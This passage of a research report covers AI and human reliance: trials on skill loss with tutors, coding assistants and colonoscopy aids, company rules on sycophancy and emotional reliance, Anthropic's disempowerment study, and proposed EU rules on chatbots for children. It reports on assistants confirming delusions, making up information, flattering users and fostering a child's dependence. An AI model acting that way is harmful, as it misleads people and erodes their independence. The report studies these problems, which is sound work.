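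## A maths tutor, a coding assistant and a medical aid: what happens to skills

Researchers can test skills more directly than attachment by taking the AI away and counting right answers. They have done this with school students and programmers, and have compared doctors' results before and after an AI aid was introduced. People tend to learn less when AI does a task for them, but the evidence that AI erodes skills they already have is much weaker.

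### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots built on GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and students then practised on a set of problems. Finally they took an exam without books or laptops, in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

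- books and notes only;
- books and notes plus "GPT Base", a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT;
- books and notes plus "GPT Tutor", which had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from teachers, and instructions to give hints but never the full answer.

The main analysis covers 839 students in grades 9 to 11. The table gives their average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier marks.

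| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, puts the exam loss at a modest 0.19 standard deviations. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and barely changed exam scores.

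The students misjudged both effects. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

### One problem, two designs

One practice problem was to find the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. Rearranging the given equation gives *y* = (2/3)*x* + 5/3, so its slope is 2/3. Parallel lines have the same slope, so the new line is *y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2), which simplifies to 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0.

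An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions that the researchers gave each chatbot. They told GPT Base to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so if a student just asked for the answer, it would typically write out the solution, which the student could copy.

GPT Tutor would ask what the student had done so far. If they had done nothing, it would ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If they said the slope was 2, it would point out that the equation wasn't yet in a form that shows the slope. If they suggested 2*x* − 3*y* + *c* = 0, it would confirm this and leave them to find *c*. Putting in *x* = −2 and *y* = 3 gives −4 − 9 + *c* = 0, so *c* is 13.

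In the exam, students might then have to find the line through (1, 4) parallel to 3*x* − 2*y* + 1 = 0. A student who worked out *c* has already done every step this needs, while a student who copied the answer has done none of them. GPT Base took over the task, which is replacement, and GPT Tutor was designed for augmentation. Both used the same model, so the difference came from a page of instructions. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its students did no better in the exam than students with textbooks.

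GPT-4 also often got these problems wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered students' practice scores, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that it affected their scores on the matching exam problems. They conclude that students mostly copied answers without trying to understand them. Students had good reason to copy, because practice scores counted towards their grades.

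The trial can't show how much of GPT Tutor's advantage came from withholding answers and how much from having the correct ones. A current model would make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but if copying caused the harm, more accurate answers wouldn't prevent it.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs for them, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

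The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, which is probably how they learned to do it.

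AI didn't save much time, either. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
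| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. So using AI apparently didn't lower the scores of half of its users. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who understand programming better may be more inclined to ask about concepts. The score of 86% comes from two people.

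The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would know after a month of using Trio. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the loss is larger with AI agents that write code on their own, because the user no longer has to think about what to ask.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also makes people less willing to keep trying. In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had help from GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

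The comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could pass that check by copying, so more weak students probably stayed in their group. A second experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points (71% for the AI group against 77% for the other group), or 0.20 standard deviations, almost the same as in the Turkish exam. The gap in skipped problems, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant.

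In that experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had scored similarly beforehand, but here too people chose how to use the tool.

The participants are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in ten minutes. They had missed some practice, and they may have got used to instant answers and decided that the last problems weren't worth the effort, since their pay didn't depend on their score. Liu and colleagues worry that such effects accumulate over months of daily use, but they didn't test this.

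Ordinary study shows signs of change too. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths programme sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on an interactive graph. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto report that students also learned less, which suggests they weren't just studying more efficiently.

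Newer evidence also suggests that a tutor's design matters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which a model adapted for teaching helped students correct misconceptions as well as human tutors did. The trial measured immediate success, so it doesn't show whether students remembered what they had learned.

### Colonoscopies without AI

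Unlike the students and programmers, who were learning something new, the 19 doctors studied in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches a live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. As part of another trial, the clinics switched it on for some days and off for others.

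The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, but they found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have come to rely on the AI's marks and become less focused without them. An earlier experiment had found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used such a system.

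This was an observational study, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come or how long the doctors had spent searching.

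Results from the days with AI add to the doubt. A randomised trial had found that this device raises detection by about a fifth, which would have lifted the original 28.4% to about 34%. But with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. A loss of skill that appears only when the AI is off can't explain that. The result is roughly what we'd expect if doctors whose skills hadn't changed would have found adenomas in about 22% of the new patients without AI. It could also mean that the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on.

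*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skills. A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doesn't support the Polish result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate afterwards was significantly different from its rate at the start.

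Both results could still be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still switching back and forth. Doctors who switch may be less attentive on days without AI, then recover once they stop using it for good. That would be a problem of attention more than a loss of skill. But all the doctors in the Norwegian study went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

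Some evidence even suggests that AI helps doctors in training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. With so few doctors, individual talent could easily explain the difference.

### Tools that automate and tools that collaborate

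In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika argue that AI should more often be designed to work with experts. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useless without a trained person. Both kinds can be good, but they criticize tools that try to automate a task and aren't reliable enough to run without a person standing by to correct them. That person gets little practice, and little help when the tool fails.

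One of Autor and Manyika's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little recent practice at flying by hand. Faced with at least 19 warning and caution messages, they stalled the plane, which could still fly, and it crashed. Autor and Manyika prefer the heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. With this display, the pilot flies throughout and so stays in practice.

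The Turkish trial partly supports Autor and Manyika. GPT Base was an unreliable automation tool, and its users learned less. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the AI had the correct solution to every problem, and people who had used it still did worse afterwards. Reliability matters for getting a task done, but even perfect automation removes the practice people need to learn. Autor and Manyika mention that AI can take away chances to learn on the job, but their main argument is about tools that fail and doesn't cover this harm.

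Shen and Tamkin's coding assistant could write every line, which makes it an automation tool, yet half of the people they classified used it as a collaborator and learned a lot. This fits Autor and Manyika's view that the outcome depends on the user's choices as well as the tool's design. But Liu and colleagues' participants mostly asked for answers, so when a tool can be used either way, people will often use it for automation.

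Colonoscopy is the hardest case for the argument. The AI marks a spot, while the doctor steers the instrument and decides what to do, much like a pilot with a heads-up display. If the Polish result is right, a collaboration tool weakened its users' performance. Autor and Manyika could reasonably reply that the system automates the search and leaves only the decision to the doctor. But almost every tool automates something, so their distinction is little help in predicting what happens to skills until someone specifies which part of the work keeps a person competent.

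### When losing a skill is a fair trade

Calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, but hardly anyone wants to give up calculators to regain that skill. Learning a skill takes time that people could spend on something else, so an AI that makes a skill unnecessary may benefit its users.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, accept this. They study autonomy within a particular domain, such as medicine or finance. This autonomy requires the competence to make informed judgements in that domain and values that are the person's own. They say a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if the programmer and the AI together write better code than the programmer used to. They are much more worried about people losing the ability to make decisions. Their analysis and the cases above suggest that losing a skill is a fair trade under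 three conditions.

First, the tool has to be available when people need it. Suppose an AI raises a doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 34% when it is on, but the doctor's rate without it drops to 22%. The doctor finds more adenomas than before only if the AI is on for more than half the patients. A hospital could arrange that, but a student can't take GPT Base into an exam, and the people who relied on GPT-4o for their work couldn't stop OpenAI from withdrawing it.

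Second, someone or something else has to catch the tool's errors. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a broken shovel looks broken and radiologists learn to recognise a spoiled scan, but a wrong answer from AI often looks just like a right one. People who have lost a skill are worse at spotting such errors. They may also lose the confidence to overrule the AI, which Buijsman and colleagues call metacognitive deskilling. Programmers can catch some errors with automatic tests. In colonoscopy, if the doctor and the AI both miss an adenoma, nobody may find out until it has become cancer.

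Third, the person must not need the skill to judge what to do. A programmer can probably forget the exact commands in Trio without much harm, but needs to understand why a program fails to supervise an AI that writes one. Finding the equation of a line prepares a student for later maths, even if they never do it as an adult. The woman with the email could let ChatGPT correct her grammar for the rest of her life and lose little, but the decision whether to confront her colleague depends on how much the friendship still matters to her.

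People may not notice when they are making a bad trade. The Turkish students with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less, and someone who never acquired a skill can't easily judge what it would have been worth. Occasional practice without the tool would help people keep a skill and notice if they are losing it. Bastani and colleagues note that US aviation regulators have advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot for this reason. Hospitals could have doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI, but if the AI helps doctors find more adenomas, those patients would get worse care.

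## What AI companies instruct their assistants to do about reliance

In the Turkish trial, a page of instructions determined whether a chatbot did students' work for them or made them do it themselves. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are much longer sets of published instructions for the assistants that the general public uses. Both companies want their assistants to serve people's longer-term interests, but they mostly leave the model to work out what that means for a particular person.

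### The rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 21, 2026, and was written mainly by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request. Claude should not flatter people, tell white lies or try to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" against their genuine interest. It should be engaging only as a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because the friendship is good for them.

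OpenAI revises its Model Spec more often. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 29, 2026 version, which rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to this report's definition of augmentation.

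OpenAI's most specific rule on emotional reliance is a section called "Respect real-world ties", which the company added to its Model Spec on October 27, 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so no user or developer can switch it off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the substance of the rule has probably survived.

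| Subject | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term interests | Consider the user's long-term flourishing | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act (October 2026) |
| Engagement | Be engaging only as a trusted friend is | OpenAI commits itself to optimise for user benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time on site (as described in March 2026) |
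| Flattery | Avoid sycophancy, including white lies | Avoid sycophancy by default (as described in March 2026) |
| Emotional reliance | Give support, and show care that the person has other support too | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance (October 2025) |
| Users' choices | Voice any concerns, then respect decisions about the user's own life | Let users direct the work within OpenAI's and the developer's limits (October 2026) |

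The March 2026 entries come from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains that the Spec is written mainly for people. OpenAI wants users and critics to be able to tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, and prefers to explain its reasons rather than lay down rules. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about people's needs.

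### Would the person endorse it on reflection?

Askell and colleagues consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude therefore has to predict what someone would think of a habit if they considered it calmly. Claude should be more cautious if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

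Suppose a florist wants a program that sorts her orders by delivery date but doesn't want to learn to code. Both companies would want the assistant to write it. The constitution uses nearly the same example, and OpenAI's Spec starts from helping people pursue what matters to them. The assistant still has to judge how much to explain. It might remember that she signed up for a programming course last month, and the new Spec has a subsection on using memories and other context to understand what people intend. But the assistant can't tell from that memory whether she wants a lesson today.

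A student might ask for a 1,000-word essay due tomorrow. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to look beyond the request to the person's final goals, which might be to learn history or just to pass a compulsory course. A student who wants to learn would probably regret having the assistant write the essay, while a chemistry student who only needs to pass might still be glad of it years later. OpenAI's value of care includes following relevant social norms, and a school's ban on AI-written essays could be one. But the assistant often doesn't know what the school allows, or even whether the user is a student.

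Under the constitution, Claude shouldn't assume bad intent, lecture the student or secretly write a weaker essay. Claude could offer to work from the student's own outline and explain why. It could also write the whole essay, which I don't think either company's general principles clearly forbid.

The hardest of these requests comes from a man in his sixties who has few friends and tells the assistant about his day every night. Both companies would let the assistant comfort him, but not tell him that he doesn't need anyone else. The assistant still has to decide how often to mention other people, and what to do if he says there is nobody. He might welcome a suggestion to join a walking group on the first night, but feel rejected if the assistant were still making it on the fortieth.

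He might also sincerely endorse a habit that is making him lonelier, just as participants in the French trial enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier. Reliance can even change the judgment the test depends on, since being attached to an assistant may lead a person to endorse that attachment. The assistant could correct for this by giving more weight to evidence about how such habits affect people in general, but it would then come closer to deciding for him.

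### From a document to a model's behaviour

A company has to train a model to follow these principles. In outline, it writes or generates conversations in which a principle matters, such as one where a user says that only Claude understands them. The model drafts several replies, another model scores them against the principle, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Companies combine this training with the human ratings described earlier. Anthropic says its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's answers might not always follow it.

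OpenAI acknowledges the same problem. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach the opposite of what it requires. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. When OpenAI released the October 2026 version, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the changes and that it was looking for new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

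OpenAI publishes a set of scenarios for testing its models against the Spec, which covers as many of the requirements as possible with a few examples each. It also has a separate test for emotional reliance, which its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations said included more than 1,000 difficult conversations. An automatic grader judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

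The improvement is large, but 97% is a score against OpenAI's own definition of a good reply and doesn't show whether the users in such conversations became less dependent. A score for one model also may not apply to another with the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), distinguishes an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT from a July version that remained in OpenAI's coding product.

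Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec also applies to tests based on it. He thinks that in many of its new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An assistant could learn never to tell the lonely man to avoid his family and still respond badly to him on the fortieth night.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

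Anthropic has also looked for harm in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if the person's beliefs are inaccurate, or if their value judgments or actions don't reflect their own values.

Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out largely irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential harm and four circumstances that might make harm more likely. The rates below are from Anthropic's summary.

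| What the model rated | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
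| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | The user can't get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion. Milder cases are much more common, especially on personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

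These figures are rough. The rating model agreed with human raters to within one level more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the truth in all but the severe cases. The rates also count conversations, so they can't show how many users are dependent on Claude.

The researchers looked for signs that people had acted on what Claude told them. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Signs of such distorted action appeared in about 1 in 5,600 conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not tell Claude.

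The woman who asked for help with an email could easily have the same regret if she sent her colleague a harsh draft. But if the email said what she meant, Sharma and colleagues wouldn't call her disempowered, even if she never wrote a difficult message on her own again. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Their study therefore misses much of the dependence on AI for skills that the previous section covered.

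### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so less often than average when they seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or taken an action that wasn't true to their values. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations highly, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

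The researchers compared different conversations and didn't ask the same people twice, so the results don't show that users' approval turned to regret. One reason they classed some conversations as harmful was that the user had expressed regret, which would naturally go with a low rating. The finding about approval in the moment is more informative. A company that trained its model on such ratings could reward behaviour that its constitution discourages.

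The researchers then tested whether Anthropic's usual training would correct for this. They used a standard scoring model, trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, to rate Claude's replies to 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to disempower someone. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups, up to 32.

Suppose half of all replies are disempowering. If the scoring model always ranked these below other replies, its top pick from a group of five would be disempowering only when all five were, about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the share would stay at 50% however large the group. In the actual test, picking from larger groups hardly changed the share, so this scoring model didn't push Claude towards or away from disempowering people. This doesn't show that the constitution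 has no effect, because the prompts were artificial and Anthropic also trains its models in other ways.

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude. They may also have sent fewer complaints about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those they rated.

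Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, because users often ask Claude to decide for them and Claude does. It also says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. This is a serious gap for someone who chats every night, because the habit could be harmful even if each conversation is fine.

### Does this treat adults like children?

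The man might object that he asked for a conversation, not advice on how to live. He knows his own life, and a friend who brought up the walking group every evening would soon be unwelcome. An assistant that tried to teach the florist to program when she wanted a working program would be just as annoying.

Both companies take this objection seriously. Askell and colleagues list lecturing, condescension and needless warnings among the things Claude should avoid, and they insist that unhelpful answers have real downsides. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write it without asking the user to justify the request.

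The endorsement test is also less paternalistic than it sounds, because it appeals to the person's own standards. If the man explains that he has tried the walking group, disliked it and values these evenings, Claude should normally accept that and drop the subject. OpenAI's rule leaves him less freedom, because he can't get ChatGPT to encourage him to rely on it alone, however carefully he has thought about it. That is paternalistic, but he can still get comfort from ChatGPT or use a companion app. The restriction seems justified to me because the assistant can't distinguish a settled choice from the effects of attachment.

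Frequent reminders about friends are harder to justify. Severe reliance appears in about 1 in 2,500 Claude conversations, so an assistant that raised the subject with everyone who wanted comfort would mostly bother people who didn't need it. Better targeting would help, because suggesting a call to a sister makes sense for someone who has human support but may hurt someone whose support has collapsed. In the disempowerment study, most conversations with moderate or severe reliance showed that the user had some human support, and about a quarter showed that it had collapsed.

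A rule against fostering reliance also gives little guidance on how to gently reduce it in people who are already attached. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* objects that OpenAI, for all its careful thinking about how warm a model should seem, overlooks the bonds many people have already formed. A suddenly more distant assistant could feel like a loss to them, as the withdrawals of GPT-4o did.

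In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise the constitution for leaving its ethical terms undefined and want Anthropic to base them on human rights law. This would give outsiders a firmer standard for judging the company. But human rights law is unlikely to settle whether an assistant should write a student's essay or mention the walking group again, so the model would still have to use judgment.

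### Can companies be trusted to limit use?

Other critics worry instead that companies will do too little about reliance because they profit from use. Askell and colleagues say that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. OpenAI promises not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site", but it decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders can't see what it optimises. Neither company's document gives users a clear way to enforce its commitments, whereas the duties of loyalty that some lawyers propose would.

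Companies have some selfish reasons to limit dependence. One of the three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, and lawsuits over users' deaths can cause both. This gives companies a strong reason to prevent scandals, but a much weaker reason to worry about a monthly subscriber who is slightly lonelier than he would otherwise be.

Some of the companies' behaviour also counts against the most cynical view. Anthropic published a study showing that its users like potentially harmful conversations and that these may be getting more common. On the day OpenAI released its new Spec, it made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its Free and Go plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Those plans carry advertising, so the extra time people spend on them is worth most to the company. The main GPT-6 model for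 Plus and Pro subscribers didn't change. OpenAI hasn't shown whether the update reduced use, so we don't know whether it cost the company any revenue.

Research by outsiders would be better evidence than a company's good intentions. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three research institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage through its privacy-preserving analysis tool. The researchers could ask questions Anthropic might not have chosen, though the company still controls the data and the tool. A more demanding test would track an assistant's heaviest users for months before and after a change meant to reduce dependence, with outsiders free to publish the results even if use and revenue had fallen.

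## The European Union's proposed rules on emotional dependence

OpenAI can drop its rule against encouraging emotional reliance at any time. On September 17, 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a similar rule that would bind companies whose chatbots children can use. The rule is part of the KIDS Act, which would also restrict children's access to social media. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents the act as protection from risky digital services and AI systems. On November 11, the Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover consumers of all ages.

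Neither proposal is in force. The public could comment on the KIDS Act until November 26, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* (2026), and the Commission will summarise the responses for lawmakers. Both proposals need the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can demand changes.

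### From care robots to AI companions

The European Parliament raised the problem in a resolution on robotics in February 2017, long before ChatGPT existed. It said that robots should complement human abilities rather than replace them. It asked for special attention to emotional bonds between people and robots, particularly among children, older people and people with disabilities, and warned that replacing human carers could make care less humane. Turkle had similar worries about Paro. In a model code attached to the resolution, Parliament asked designers to make sure people could recognise a robot as a robot. The resolution was not legally binding, and it dealt mainly with who should pay when a robot causes damage.

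The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI practices that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, or that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both practices could lead to dependence, but the bans apply only where the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That is hard to show when an AI companion's messages are all friendly and its user slowly stops seeing other people.

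Many chatbots otherwise only have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*. Turkle's experiment with Cog suggests that this disclosure won't protect children much. In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls the AI Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependence "feeble".

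On November 26, 2025, the European Parliament passed a resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions (*Protection of minors online*, 2025). The committee that drafted it had called for a minimum age of 16 for using social media and AI companions without parental consent, and for a default ban on the most harmful addictive practices aimed at minors (European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The full Parliament kept the age limit. The limit can keep younger children away from AI companions, but it doesn't change how those products work for a 17-year-old or an adult. The resolution is only a request to the Commission. Parliament's research service returned to the subject in a briefing in May 2026, but its briefings are background reading for members and have no legal force.

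### What Article 14 would require

Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act contains its main rules on chatbots, which cover both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the duties are the same for both, so a product's category makes little difference. Covering both makes sense because people often start looking for emotional support while using an ordinary assistant for something else.

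If minors can use its chatbot, a company would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- stop the chatbot, by default, from using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before release;
- monitor the risks after release, unless it is a micro or small enterprise;
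- give parents tools to allow and control access by children under 13.

Companies would face further rules for chatbots inside social networks, video platforms or games. They couldn't switch these chatbots on automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and would have to make opting out easy.

The exemption for small companies is hard to justify. In EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A company that size can rent a language model and offer an AI companion to large numbers of children. Dependence may take months to develop, so monitoring after release is the duty most likely to reveal it, but small companies would be exempt from that duty.

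Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that companies would have to treat every user as a minor until an age check showed otherwise. The woman with the email might therefore have to prove her age before ChatGPT could remember her colleague. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce these duties, while data protection authorities would still deal with the use of personal data. Galissaire warns that several laws could apply to the same feature, so the authorities would need to coordinate.

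Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal is narrower than her statement. Roeingh reads it as allowing companionship but restricting the designs that could turn it into dependence.

### A companion that remembers a lonely child

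On Monday evening Mia, who is 12, tells her AI companion that nobody sat with her at lunch. On Tuesday it asks whether lunch was any better. It says it missed her while she was at school and that it will always be there for her. When she says goodnight, it urges her to come back tomorrow.

Roeingh uses a similar companion to show that each message can look harmless while weeks of messages teach a child to rely on AI for support, perhaps instead of on other people. Nobody has applied Article 14 yet, but it would probably affect this companion as follows.

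| What the companion does | Would Article 14 stop it? |
|---|---|
| Asks about Monday's lunch | Yes, by default, because the question uses an earlier conversation |
| Says it missed her | Probably, because it claims a feeling that belongs to a relationship |
| Promises always to be there | Probably, for the same reason |
| Urges her to come back tomorrow | Probably, if it asks as a friend would; a neutral reminder is less clear |
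| Says that eating lunch alone sounds hard | Not on its own |
| Answers patiently at any hour | No |

If the company removed the first four features, Mia could still tell the companion about lunch every evening and get a kind answer. Many young Europeans say they like that AI is always available and doesn't judge them, and Article 14 would not change either of these qualities. Mia might still become dependent, though the companion would encourage this less openly.

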